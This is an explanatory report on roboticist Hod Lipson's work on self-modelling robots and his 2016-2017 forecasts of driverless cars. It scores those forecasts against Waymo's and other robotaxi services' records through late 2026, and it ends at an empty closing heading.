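# Hod Lipson's Forecasts on Self-Aware Machines and Driverless Cars, and How They Have Fared

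## Before the dates: what Lipson meant by a self-aware machine, 2006 to 2015

Hod Lipson, born in Haifa in 1967, is an American roboticist. He taught at Cornell University for 14 years before moving in 2015 to Columbia University, where he directs the Creative Machines Lab. He works on robots that evolve, copy themselves or model their own bodies. He has also made public forecasts about self-aware machines and driverless cars, and he and Melba Kurman wrote a book about driverless cars, *Driverless* (2016).

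It is harder to tell whether a machine is self-aware than whether a car has a driver, because nobody has agreed on how to check. Lipson uses "self-aware" in a technical sense that grew out of particular robots, so his early predictions are hard to read correctly without knowing what those robots did.

### The starfish robot

Engineers usually write by hand the mathematical model a robot uses to plan its movements. If a part breaks, the model is wrong and the plans fail. A robot can also learn to move without a model, by physical trial and error, but this takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, which are slow and can damage the machine. In *Resilient Machines* (*Science*, 2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson described a robot that worked out a model of its own body from a handful of movements and revised it after being damaged. The robot used this model, which they called a self-model,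 to predict how it would move.

The machine, which became known as the starfish, had four legs and eight motorised joints. Two sensors measured how far its main body tilted. Sensors in the joints only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles, so tilt was the only evidence the program had about the body's shape. The researchers gave the program the basic laws of physics and the number of limb segments, eight, but not how the segments were connected. The segments could have formed a chain, like a snake, or any of many branching patterns.

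The procedure ran as follows.

1. The robot makes an arbitrary movement and records the resulting tilt.
2. The program generates 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body, and adjusts them by a partly random search until they reproduce the recorded tilt as closely as possible.
3. The program looks for the next movement on which the 15 candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the extra data.
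5. After 16 rounds the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches, purely in simulation, for a way of making it move forward. The physical robot then carries out the result.

Step 3 is the new part of the method. If every candidate predicts the same tilt for a movement, the result can't help choose between them. To find out how much the choice of movement mattered, the team tested two comparison methods, each with the same number of physical movements (16) and about the same computing effort (roughly 250,000 simulations). One made 16 random movements and did all its modelling afterwards. The other alternated modelling with random movements. The team ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

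| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in length of damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the best method got the body plan wrong more often than right, and with 30 runs per method, a gap of five or six could be partly luck. The last row is stronger evidence, because the error fell by more than half on a damaged leg 9.7 cm long.

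A robot in this position cannot check its self-model against the truth. But the team found that runs whose candidates disagreed more also tended to have larger real errors (a moderate rank correlation of 0.425), so they used the best model from the run that ended in the most agreement. The program used that model to produce 30 gaits, and the physical robot tried each one. It moved forward fairly consistently, though the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. It did not move forward consistently under 30 random behaviours.

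Then the researchers took off the lower part of one leg. Lipson later said "we removed a leg", which slightly overstates it. The program resumed from its best model. For this stage it kept the arrangement of the limbs fixed and re-estimated only their sizes, which is a narrower problem than discovering a body from nothing. The program found the shortened leg, and the search in simulation produced a new gait that kept the robot moving.

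Outside comment focused on the engineering. Peter Weiss, reporting for Science News, quoted the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, who welcomed a new approach to making robots compensate for damage. The Science paper suggests only that this kind of exploration may matter for "higher levels of machine cognition". Lipson went further in Cornell's press release, reposted as *Robot Adapts to Injury* (2006). He said the work shed light on machine consciousness, which he described as "all about internal models".

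### Two controllers in one robot

Lipson next had a machine model its own decision-making. In *Towards Self-reflecting Machines*, Zagal and Lipson (2011) put two controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands, into one robot. They had presented the work at a conference in 2009, and the press covered it in February 2011, when Lipson described it at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

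The first controller, which they called innate, simply reacted to sensor input. In the version described in Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, it earned rewards for chasing dots of blue light and avoiding red ones. The second, "reflective" controller built a model of the first by observing how it behaved and whether it succeeded, without access to its inner workings.

The researchers then reversed the rules, so that red dots earned the reward. Retraining by the usual evolutionary methods would have taken thousands of physical trials. Instead, the reflective controller filtered the sensor data going to the first controller, so that red dots registered as blue and blue as red. The first controller, which was unchanged, then produced the right behaviour after four to ten physical trials.

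The saving is real, but the task suited the method, because a filter can completely undo a swap of colours. Zagal and Lipson describe their filters as exploiting the innate controller's existing capabilities, so a task that needed a skill the controller lacked would be a much harder test. Lipson's group also had one robot do what he called "basically mind reading", watching another wheel erratically towards a light until it could predict the other's path well enough to lay a trap.

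### Self-awareness as a matter of degree

Lipson gave his fullest definition later, in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *Curious About Consciousness?*, but it also fits the earlier robots. "A system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware," he said. A machine simulates itself, in this sense, when it uses its self-model to predict the result of an action before taking it. How self-aware it is depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. A robot that can predict where its hand will be in a second has a little self-awareness. For Lipson, "why am I here?" is the same kind of question over a longer stretch of time.

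The advantage of this definition is that it can be measured. Lipson compares a robot's learned self-model with the model an engineer would write by hand, and the learned one does well if it predicts the robot's movements at least as accurately. He prefers robots to disembodied programs because a robot has a boundary, which determines what counts as the "self" in the simulation. He also thinks that having to build the machine protects him from vague language, which he regards as the philosophers' weakness.

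The drawback is that the word now covers very modest machines. By this standard the starfish robot was already slightly self-aware in 2006. Emily Monosson, in *Can Life Evolve from Wires and Plastic?*, a profile from Lipson's Cornell years, wrote without qualification that he had "already produced a self-aware robot". Lipson's team also tried the idea on a model bridge, using sensors to track vibrations across its frame. He told *Scientific American* that in simulations it could identify weakened joints much sooner than traditional methods. He granted that the bridge would not "suddenly wake up one day and say hello", but thought it had a self-image in a primitive sense.

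Most people who hear that machines will become self-aware have something larger in mind. They may mean human-level self-awareness, in which a machine reflects on its own thoughts, motives and future roughly as a person does. Lipson called this the "holy grail" of his research, so he did not think he had achieved it. Or they may mean phenomenal consciousness, in which it feels like something to be the machine, as it feels like something to be in pain. An error measured in centimetres has no obvious bearing on that. A robot might predict its own movements perfectly and feel nothing, and neither the 2006 experiments nor the work with the two-controller robot could show whether a machine felt anything.

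Lipson accepts that philosophers may reject his definition, but he replies that the alternatives are too vague to build or test. This is a fair defence of a research programme. It is a weaker defence of a prediction that depends on small amounts of self-simulation growing into something like a human mind. He told Quanta Magazine that modelling the body and modelling the mind were in his view "all the same thing", but called this a hypothesis and said that expecting it to reach human level was "completely a leap of faith".

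Bongard, his co-author on the starfish robot paper, had already suggested that complexity might limit this growth. He told Scientific American in 2011 that these robots had perhaps eight or a dozen moving parts, and that it was an open question whether a much more complex machine could still form a good model of itself. Lipson conceded something similar in 2019, when his lab's newest robot was an arm with four degrees of freedom. He said a humanoid with 800 might have been too much for the AI of the day.

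### A direction without a year

Lipson was wary of timetables from the start. He opened his March 2007 TED talk, *Building "self-aware" robots* (Lipson, 2007), by asking where the robots were, since people had been hearing for 40 years that they were "coming soon". He then showed the starfish and a set of self-copying cubes, and admitted that such machines were not very useful in themselves. The word "self-aware" appears in the title but not in the transcript. He ended with what may be a prediction, saying that engineers should stop designing machines by hand and let them evolve and learn, as children do, and that "perhaps that's the way we'll get there", but he gave no date and did not make clear exactly what "there" meant.

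Lipson came closer to a forecast in June 2010. Scientific American's *12 Events That Will Change Everything* rated how likely each of a dozen possible developments was by 2050, including machine self-awareness. Lipson argued that more complex tasks force people to build machines that look after themselves, because designers can foresee fewer of the problems. As machines get better at learning how to learn, he said, "I think that leads down the path to consciousness and self-awareness."

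The magazine chose the year 2050 and applied it to all twelve events, from human cloning to an asteroid collision. Its editors also rated machine self-awareness "likely", which the economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post called *Yawn, World Remade*, took to mean a chance above 50%. He wondered why they had then given it only some 700 words. Of the people quoted in the article, only the game designer Will Wright put any limit on the wait, saying that self-improving machines could arrive "in our lifetime". Lipson described a path to self-aware machines but gave no date, so 2050 should not be treated as his deadline.

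His remarks of February 2011 are even vaguer as forecasts. A "holy grail" is an aim, and someone can pursue one for a whole career without predicting success. He again gave no year when he told Monosson, "I want to evolve something that is life", and said he expected the work to lead to "loss of control", because the more people automate, the less they know what will come out.

The poet and naturalist Diane Ackerman portrayed Lipson in *The Human Age*, and Salon ran an excerpt in September 2014. A blog summary of the excerpt, *kids, your chance to study robotics* (2014), describes his goal as a self-aware species, *Robot sapiens*, whose family tree might first split into artificial intelligence and artificial life. The summary gives no date for the species or the split.

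### What a forecast needs

A forecast can be scored only if it has an event, a date, and a resolution criterion, meaning something observable that would settle whether the event happened. "Machines will become self-aware" describes an event of sorts but has no date or criterion. The magazine's version had a date but no criterion, so two people could look at the same robot on the last day of 2050 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

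Lipson could have used his own benchmark to make a forecast that anyone could check, such as "by 2020 a robot with twenty joints will learn a self-model as accurate as the one its engineers wrote". But that forecast would have been about self-awareness only in his sense, and much less interesting to readers of a magazine feature about the year 2050.

Driverless cars are better suited to this treatment, and they were close to Lipson's work. In *Here comes the future*, Ackerman noticed two old entries from the DARPA Challenge, the US military research agency's contest for driverless vehicles, near Lipson's lab at Cornell. Lipson has used such cars to explain why self-models matter, since people will trust their lives to a machine that should detect when something in it has gone wrong.

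Driver assist is automation that needs a human to supervise or take over, even if it steers, brakes and changes lanes for hours without anyone touching the wheel. A driverless car drives with no human ready to take over, so the passenger can sleep or the front seats can be empty. People often call both "self-driving", so a forecast of self-driving cars by a given year can be right about driver assist and wrong about driverless cars.

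## The driverless-car forecasts of 2016 and 2017

Between April 2016 and May 2017, Lipson or people publicising his work made at least five forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive. Most come from interviews and publicity around *Driverless*, which MIT Press published in September 2016.

In April 2016 Lipson expected driverless cars "within a few years". Later that year he gave a longer time range in *From Food to Vehicles, Robots Will Be Everywhere*, an interview with a 3D-printing news site. Columbia University announced the book on 14 September in Farmer's *Our Driverless Future* (2016), and that autumn Lipson answered questions in the university's Columbia Magazine. In May 2017 he spoke on a conference call for the collision repair industry, which Sanford (2017) reported in *Guild 21*.

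| Date | Wording | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | "within a few years" | roughly 2019 to 2021 | none given |
| By mid-September 2016 | "in 5-10 years" | 2021 to 2026 | none given |
| 14 September 2016 | "within the next decade" | by 2026 | none given |
| Fall 2016 | "About ten years from now it will begin" | about 2026 | all cars, 2056 or 2065 |
| May 2017 | "about 10 years", then 30 more | about 2027 | most cars, about 2057 |

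The September wording is Farmer's, not a quotation from Lipson. The book's blurb on the Penguin Random House website used a similar line, that self-driving cars would "hit the streets" in the coming decade. In one sense they already had, because Uber began picking up passengers in Pittsburgh that September in cars that mostly drove themselves. The New York Review of Books noted that a person sat behind the wheel in case of trouble, and the forecast is interesting only if it means cars without that person.

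### The arithmetic

Lipson told Columbia Magazine that the change would begin in about ten years and end "forty years from now", and added that "by 2065 all cars will be autonomous". Forty years from 2016 is 2056. The later year fits only if the forty years run from the start of adoption in about 2026, which gives 2066. But he said "from now", and 2065 may be 2056 with the last two digits swapped. His 2017 forecast of ten years and then thirty also totals forty, which gives 2057. The closest thing to a date in summaries of the book is "mid-21st century", in getAbstract's *Driverless*, which is too vague to show which year he meant.

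Lipson also changed his target from all cars in 2016 to most cars in 2017. The second is much easier to reach, because some people will keep old cars for as long as the law lets them. If he meant 2065 in the first forecast, the two fit together well, with most cars driverless by 2057 and the rest eight years later. If he meant 2056, he had weakened the forecast within a year. It seems fairest to hold him to 2065, the only calendar year he gave. Either date was cautious compared with Morgan Stanley's 2013 forecast that every car would be autonomous by 2026.

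"A few years" and "about ten years" are harder to reconcile. Lipson probably spoke loosely in April and gave a longer estimate when interviewers asked for numbers. He may instead have meant a handful of early cars by the first and the beginning of mass adoption by the second. Sanford's article, in which the new era gets under way "in earnest" after ten years, gives this reading some support. But when Columbia Magazine asked when people would "start to see" these cars, Lipson answered that in about ten years they would start in certain places and gradually spread, which puts the early cars at the ten-year mark. The ten-year forecast is the better one to score, because he repeated it and described what the beginning would look like. He also said that it was impossible to pinpoint a year, so an error of a year or two should not count for much.

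The book itself expressed less certainty. Savirimuthu (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes its warning that there is "no guarantee that such a vehicle will actually appear". Parkin (2017), reviewing *Driverless* for a transport journal, picks out a statement in the last chapter that the cars may turn out to be "just another over-hyped emerging technology".

### The missing level of control

People had been promising driverless cars since the 1930s, but Lipson thought this time was different because engineers had found the one part still missing.

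Lipson divides driving into three levels of control. Low-level control keeps the car in a straight line, changes its speed and turns it at the right angle. High-level control picks the route, such as the one from New York to Washington. Engineers had solved both long before 2016, and anyone with a navigation app uses high-level control. Mid-level control covers the tasks in between: merging, negotiating an intersection, going around an obstacle, and braking for a child chasing a ball but not for a shadow. Lipson told Columbia Magazine, "This was the part nobody knew how to do."

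For decades programmers tried to make cars drive themselves using hand-written rules. A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" is useless until the software can tell which part of the camera image is a pedestrian, and to the software an image is an array of numbers. In a passage quoted by Savirimuthu, the book says that without a robust way to classify every object a car might meet, "it is impossible to write rules to guide the car's response". Lipson gave the collision repairers the example of the DARPA Challenge. In the first race, in 2004, no car got further than about seven miles. Cornell's car stopped in front of an overpass because its software did not recognize that it could drive underneath. In the second race, in 2005 (Lipson misremembered it as 2006), five cars finished and Stanford's won. By then, he said, the teams had begun to drive the cars around and let them learn from examples.

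Deep learning took this much further. It trains neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable connections, on huge numbers of examples, in this case images from cameras on cars. Lipson compared the algorithm to an engine and the data to its fuel. Both had improved, as computers had become faster and cheaper and the number of cameras on cars had risen sharply from around 2014. He said in 2017 that a car could now tell a child from a fire hydrant, which it could not do five years earlier. He concluded that mid-level control had "been solved in the last couple of years".

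Lipson expected the effects to spread well beyond cars. Some evolutionary biologists think the appearance of eyes set off a burst of evolution, because an animal that can see has a use for speed, camouflage and a bigger brain. He thought machine vision would set off a similar burst in robotics.

Deep learning also lets cars pool their experience. What one networked car learns can pass to all the others, so each could have "a thousand lifetimes of experience" within a year. Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, a long extract from the book, uses 15,000 miles as a year's driving for one person. Sixty years of that is 900,000 miles, so a thousand lifetimes is 900 million miles. Google's cars, which Lipson thought were in the lead, had covered two million miles in total by May 2017. Footage from cars with human drivers could fill part of the gap. Pooling explains why driverless cars would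 improve quickly once there were a great many of them, but it is much less help in predicting when the first ones would be good enough to release.

Lipson also claimed that cars that pool their experience "will have experienced every possible situation". His Columbia colleague Matei Ciocarlie disagreed at a public discussion, apparently in April 2018, which Columbia Engineering's *Faculty Tech Talk* records. Ciocarlie expected cars that could handle every type of road to arrive later than people tended to think, partly because of the "long tail" of very rare events. Some of these events eventually happen, and people get through them with a common sense that engineers have found hard to reproduce. Lipson replied that the cars could save lives before anyone solved that problem. That is a good reason to release them early, but in making this argument he gave up his claim that they will have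 experienced every possible situation.

The plan also leaves the roads unchanged. In the 1930s, General Motors had envisioned putting the intelligence into the highway, which Lipson said cost too much per mile. The book also rejects the modern version, with transponders in the road and beacons in the cars, according to a review in Inside Higher Ed. Parkin thought the authors dismissed connected roads before making the case that cars could do without them. If they were right, though, nobody had to wait for governments to rebuild the roads, which makes a date ten years away easier to believe.

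### The case against driver assist

In 2016, most carmakers planned to develop driverless cars gradually. They would refine driver assist, then offer limited self-driving on a few expensive models, probably on highways, and then bring it to cheaper ones. The US Department of Transportation and the Society of Automotive Engineers had drawn up similar stages. Lipson and Kurman thought this route was dangerous and that companies should go straight to cars with no human driver, as Google was trying to do.

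They object to what they call split responsibility, in which two parties share a critical task and each may assume that the other is taking care of it. Because driving is tedious, people gladly hand it over to the software and stop watching, and then the software hands it back in an emergency. The extract in Nautilus compares this with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board. The autopilot shut down unexpectedly, and the pilots, confused and out of practice, made a series of fatal errors. Drivers who rarely drive would get out of practice in the same way.

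The authors also had some evidence from cars. In 2012 Google let employees use self-driving Lexuses for the freeway part of their commute and told them to pay attention the whole time. Cameras in the cars showed people relaxing, and one turned all the way around to look for a phone charger in the back seat. Google later decided to work only on full autonomy.

Researchers at Virginia Tech put 12 drivers on a test track with software that handled lane-keeping, speed and braking. With the lane-keeping on, seven of them watched a DVD at some point and three read. The drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. But the researchers had supplied the reading matter and entertainment, told the drivers to imagine a long trip, and put a companion in the car who was watching a DVD. Lipson and Kurman acknowledge that the study was small and that some drivers resisted the distractions.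 The study is decent evidence that people will stop paying attention if the car lets them. Lipson and Kurman infer from this that there is a "tipping point" beyond which driver assist causes more crashes than it prevents, but the study does not show that.

Lipson saw the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 as an example of the same problem. The driver was relying on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assist system, when the car hit a truck that the system had failed to detect. Lipson called an "almost fully autonomous" system "dangerously deceptive".

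Carmakers could partly answer Lipson with his own argument about data, because driver-assist cars carry cameras too, and ordinary customers can collect far more examples than a test fleet. Still, he regarded driver assist as a mistake, so he can't have been forecasting that it would become common in ten years.

### 400,000 miles between collisions

Lipson wanted governments to set a minimum level of safety and let any car that met it drive freely. He and Kurman proposed a minimum of 400,000 miles between collisions, which he described as twice as good as the average human. By his figures, the average person has a collision about every 200,000 miles.

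The number is definite, but whether Google's cars met it depends on which collisions count. By late 2016, according to The New York Review of Books, the cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles and been in eighteen accidents, only one of which was considered the car's fault. Counting all eighteen gives about one accident per 83,000 miles, which fails Lipson's test badly. The cars pass easily if only the accident considered the car's fault counts, since that is one in 1.5 million miles. The people riding in the cars had also taken over hundreds of times, possibly thousands, so neither figure shows how the software would have done alone.

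Lipson called the standard "a fairly simple proposition" and did not understand why it was taking so long. He said that cars killed 28,000 people a week worldwide, so every week of delay meant that many more deaths. (getAbstract's summary gives 1.2 million deaths a year, or about 23,000 a week.) He thought the remaining questions were about safety rules and liability, "not technological problems". The notes on Digital Podcast for a January 2017 podcast with both authors also described driverless cars as a people problem and "just around the corner".

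This is hard to reconcile with the book. The New York Review of Books quotes it as saying that no robotic operating system had yet mastered real-time reaction speed, "99.999% reliability" and better than human perception. The book also says that the last technical step, reliable perception, "could prove to be a long haul". Software can tell a child from a hydrant in almost every image and still fail too often for a car to go without a driver. When Lipson said that mid-level control was solved, he seems to have meant that the method worked. Reaching the required reliability was still an engineering problem of unknown length, which regulators could not have solved by choosing a number.

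In the later discussion with Ciocarlie, Lipson set a lower standard, saying cars should go on the road "the moment they are as good as an average driver". By his earlier figures, that would halve the threshold to 200,000 miles.

### The side forecasts

Lipson expected adoption to be patchy. He suggested that New York might require every car in Manhattan to be autonomous, or that the technology might start in vacation resorts, in "some brave city like Detroit", or in trucks before private cars. These were only examples, so he would not be wrong if adoption began somewhere else.

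He was more confident that people would travel more miles, because driverless cars are convenient and elderly and disabled people who can't drive could use them. The extra travel made him and Kurman less certain of their initial assumption that the cars would be good for the environment, though smoother driving and smaller, lighter vehicles would help. He also expected more cars to be sold, whoever owned them, and many truck and taxi drivers to lose their jobs.

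The book says that the steering wheel "will disappear", along with the need for side mirrors and tail lights, but gives no year. In 2017 Lipson added that buyers would look for a third rating, after horsepower and mileage, showing how much safer a car was than a human driver. His example was a car rated 80% safer. If that means 80% fewer collisions, the car would average a million miles between them, well above the minimum he had proposed.

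Lipson described the future of repair work differently to different audiences. In 2016 he told Columbia Magazine that the body shop, "where people fix cars after collisions", was "going away". In 2017 he told people who run body shops that there would be fewer collision repairs but many more mechanical ones, and that anyone in the auto industry "should be overjoyed". The two accounts partly agree, because he had also said in 2016 that more cars would mean more maintenance. But "fewer" collision repairs is a milder forecast than body shops "going away", and a shop that only does collision repairs would not gain much from a boom in mechanical work.

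## What happened on the roads, 2017 to December 2026

When Lipson spoke to the collision repairers in May 2017, nobody could hail a car with an empty driver's seat. The companies closest to offering one soon became more cautious. By 2018, according to Scientific American, the heads of Waymo (the former Google project), General Motors, Ford and Aurora were saying that the cars would arrive gradually, starting in tightly restricted places. That year an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

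### From one suburb to thirteen areas

In October 2020 Waymo opened what Junior Scholastic's *The Long Road Ahead* calls the world's first fully autonomous taxi service, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles there that year with nobody at the wheel, about as far as five ordinary drivers go in a year. The company added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and in 2024 its cars drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix alone.

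General Motors' subsidiary Cruise also ran robotaxis, meaning driverless cars that carry paying passengers, in Phoenix and San Francisco. In the second of the two crashes, in 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars that October. In December 2024, General Motors merged the company into the units that develop driver assist for private cars (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

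The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said robotaxis had been ordered off the streets, to the satisfaction of sceptics. That fits Cruise, but Waymo kept operating. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and called a million likely by early 2026 if the rate continued. The rate did not continue, and in November 2026 Waymo was providing a little over half a million rides a week.

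In early 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's taxis all had a human driver inside or following in a chase car. Driverless trucking has also developed slowly. In spring 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The main rival to Waymo's record is in China, where Baidu began charging for rides in cars with no one at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By late October 2025 Baidu was reporting more than 250,000 driverless rides a week.

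### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. It suspended them nationwide in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. A recall of nearly 4,000 cars followed in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Freeway rides gradually returned from late July.

The changes did not solve the problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.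 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

Waymo issued two more recalls that month, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one recall was for cars wrongly entering or approaching closed freeway lanes. There were 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. The other recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had fixed one fault before filing the recall and was still working on the other at the end of November. Its taxis were still running on city streets.

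### Did it begin in about ten years?

Lipson's ten-year forecasts point to about 2026 or 2027, but "begin" could mean several things.

| Forecast | Meaning of "begin" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Within a few years" (April 2016) | First public service | Right: October 2020 |
| "Within a few years" | Service in many cities | Too early by about five years |
| "5-10 years" and "within the next decade" (September 2016) | Service in many cities | Right: five US cities in 2025, 13 areas by November 2026 |
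| "About ten years" (fall 2016, May 2017) | First public service | Six or seven years too late |
| "About ten years" | Service in many cities | About right |
| "About ten years" | A private buyer can own one | Apparently not yet met, with about a year left |

Lipson's forecasts fare worst when judged by private ownership of driverless cars, a test he did not set himself. Brooks counted only two driverless-taxi companies in the United States in mid-2026, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and neither sells cars to the public.

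Lipson told Columbia Magazine that the technology would "start in spots and gradually spread". By that description, it began in Phoenix in 2020, so his forecast was too pessimistic, which is unusual among forecasts about driverless cars. If "begin" means that the new era gets under way in earnest, as Sanford put it, 2026 is a good answer. The second reading makes his forecast look better, but it is also vaguer, and a forecaster should not get full credit for a word that could refer to any time in a six-year span.

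Brooks objects that these cars are not what people promised. Waymo's staff can send a car commands, such as to ignore a dark traffic light during a power cut or to turn left when it keeps trying to turn right. Other staff answer passengers' calls, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the result "is not autonomous driving". Still, a passenger can sleep and the front seats can be empty, which was the distinction that mattered in 2016. A remote worker who answers a car's request for advice has a different job from a driver who must be ready to brake. This report therefore counts Waymo's cars as driverless, though people still make some of the decisions.

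### Twice as safe as what?

Lipson meant his threshold of 400,000 miles between collisions to be twice as good as a human driver, or 50% fewer crashes. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no driver in the car through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the human rate was 3.77, about 5.6 times as high.

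But Lipson's threshold was about collisions, and most collisions injure nobody. A car could avoid nearly all serious crashes and still have many minor ones. Minor collisions are also hard to count fairly. For most of this period Waymo had to report any physical contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. People often don't report such bumps, and US regulators estimate that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes never reach the police.

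Teoh and colleagues tried to address this by reading the reports of driverless-car incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They then compared the incidents that met this test with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same urban areas.

| What counts as a collision | Waymo: miles per event | Humans: miles per event |
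|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash, however minor (2021–2024) | about 134,000 | no comparable figure |
| A crash worth reporting to police (2021–2024) | about 781,000 | about 246,000 |
| A crash that injures someone (Waymo's data, through June 2026) | about 1.5 million | about 265,000 |

In the first row, Waymo fails Lipson's test, though humans might fail it too if all their minor collisions were recorded. The second row is closest to what he seems to have meant, because its human figure is near his estimate of 200,000 miles. In that row, Waymo passes both halves of the test, with 68% fewer crashes. The judgments behind that number are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

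In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction than the average, with 35% fewer crashes. That beats 400,000 miles but is less than twice as good as a human driver. Waymo's own comparison for the city shows 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from the human baseline. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. That is a reasonable adjustment, but it makes a large difference and the company chose it. Injury figures also make robotaxis look a little safer because the cars often travel empty. Nearly half of the Waymos in the police-reportable crashes had nobody inside.

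Waymo had met Lipson's standard on city streets by the end of 2024. Neither comparison includes freeways, and nobody has shown that it meets the standard there. The November ban also shows a weakness in the standard. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision, so a regulator who looked only at miles between collisions would have had no reason to act while cars drove towards road workers.

### What he got right about the technology

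Lipson said in 2017 that engineers had solved mid-level control, such as merging and going around obstacles. Three years later, the Phoenix service showed that the approach could work without a driver. But mid-level control also includes recognizing a closed lane and obeying a police officer's hand signals, and in late 2026 Waymo was recalling its fleet over both. Remote workers also do mid-level control when they tell a car to turn left. If Lipson meant that the work was finished, he was wrong, because it was still unfinished nine years later.

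Lipson's colleague Matei Ciocarlie had warned about the "long tail" of rare events, and a rolling police roadblock is a good example of one. His prediction about which roads would be hardest has held up less well. In the discussion recorded by Columbia Engineering, he called the highway the easiest place to drive and expected driving to get harder on small neighbourhood streets. But Waymo carried passengers through cities for five years before taking them on California's freeways, and it later had to leave the freeways. Steering on a freeway may well be easier, but a mistake at that speed is much more dangerous.

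His argument against driver assist has held up well as a prediction about who would get to driverless cars first. Waymo and Zoox aimed at cars with no human driver. General Motors retreated to driver assist after Cruise failed, and Tesla, which built its business on driver assist, still needed people in or behind its taxis in 2026. Waymo used human supervisors for testing, but they were employees, not customers. The Uber death of 2018 fits his warning about inattention, since the employee supervising the car was looking at a phone. None of this settles his stronger claim that driver assist eventually causes more crashes than it prevents, and the robotaxi data cannot test it, because the comparison is with all human drivers, whether or not they had driver assist.

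Lipson had suggested that adoption might start in Manhattan, Detroit or vacation resorts, or with trucks, but none of these came first. Zoox launched in Las Vegas, which resembles a resort, in 2025, five years behind Phoenix. No city has required all its cars to be driverless, and Brooks thinks none has even considered it, except perhaps Singapore.

### Most cars by 2057

It is too early to judge the long-range forecasts. In early 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *The car industry is heading towards a driverless future*, Americans had 258 million light vehicles with an average age of 11.5 years and bought 17 million new ones a year. If every new car were driverless and none of those cars wore out, they would take 7.6 years to reach half the fleet, or 129 million vehicles. For the forecasts to come true, all new cars would therefore have to be driverless by about 2049.

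The fleet has since grown to roughly 290 million, people keep their cars longer, and sales are nearer 16 million. That lengthens the wait to nine years and moves the deadline up to 2048. But a sudden switch is unrealistic. If the driverless share of new cars rose evenly from zero to 100% over 20 years, it would have to start rising by about 2038, or somewhat earlier to allow for cars that wear out in the meantime.

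Most American cars could be driverless by 2057. Waymo's 4,488 cars are about one in 65,000 of the American fleet, and reaching half would require doubling the number about every two years for three decades. Waymo's rides have recently grown at around that pace, but sustaining it is much harder when there are millions of cars. The "most cars" forecast could also come true if people gave up their own cars for taxis and the total fleet shrank.

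Lipson's other long-range forecasts are harder to meet. Making all cars autonomous by 2065 would probably require a law, because cars typically last about 18 years (the fleet divided by annual sales) and some last far longer. *Driverless cars could make mass transit obsolete* (Ross, 2016) reported that Lipson told a Seattle radio host in October 2016 that most cars would have no steering wheel within 30 years. That date, 2046, is hard to reconcile with the rest because it is 11 years before his later date for most cars merely being autonomous. To meet it, nearly all new cars would have to lack a steering wheel by about 2037.

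He also told Ross that the accident rate would "begin to approach zero" as the cars took over. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes so far, many of them caused by human drivers running into its cars, so that forecast can't be tested until far fewer humans are driving. His expectations about total travel, car sales, lost jobs and body shops can't be tested until then either. His idea of a safety rating has partly come true. His example was a car 80% safer than a human driver, and Waymo publishes a figure of 82%, but for passengers and regulators rather than car buyers.

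### Other people's dates

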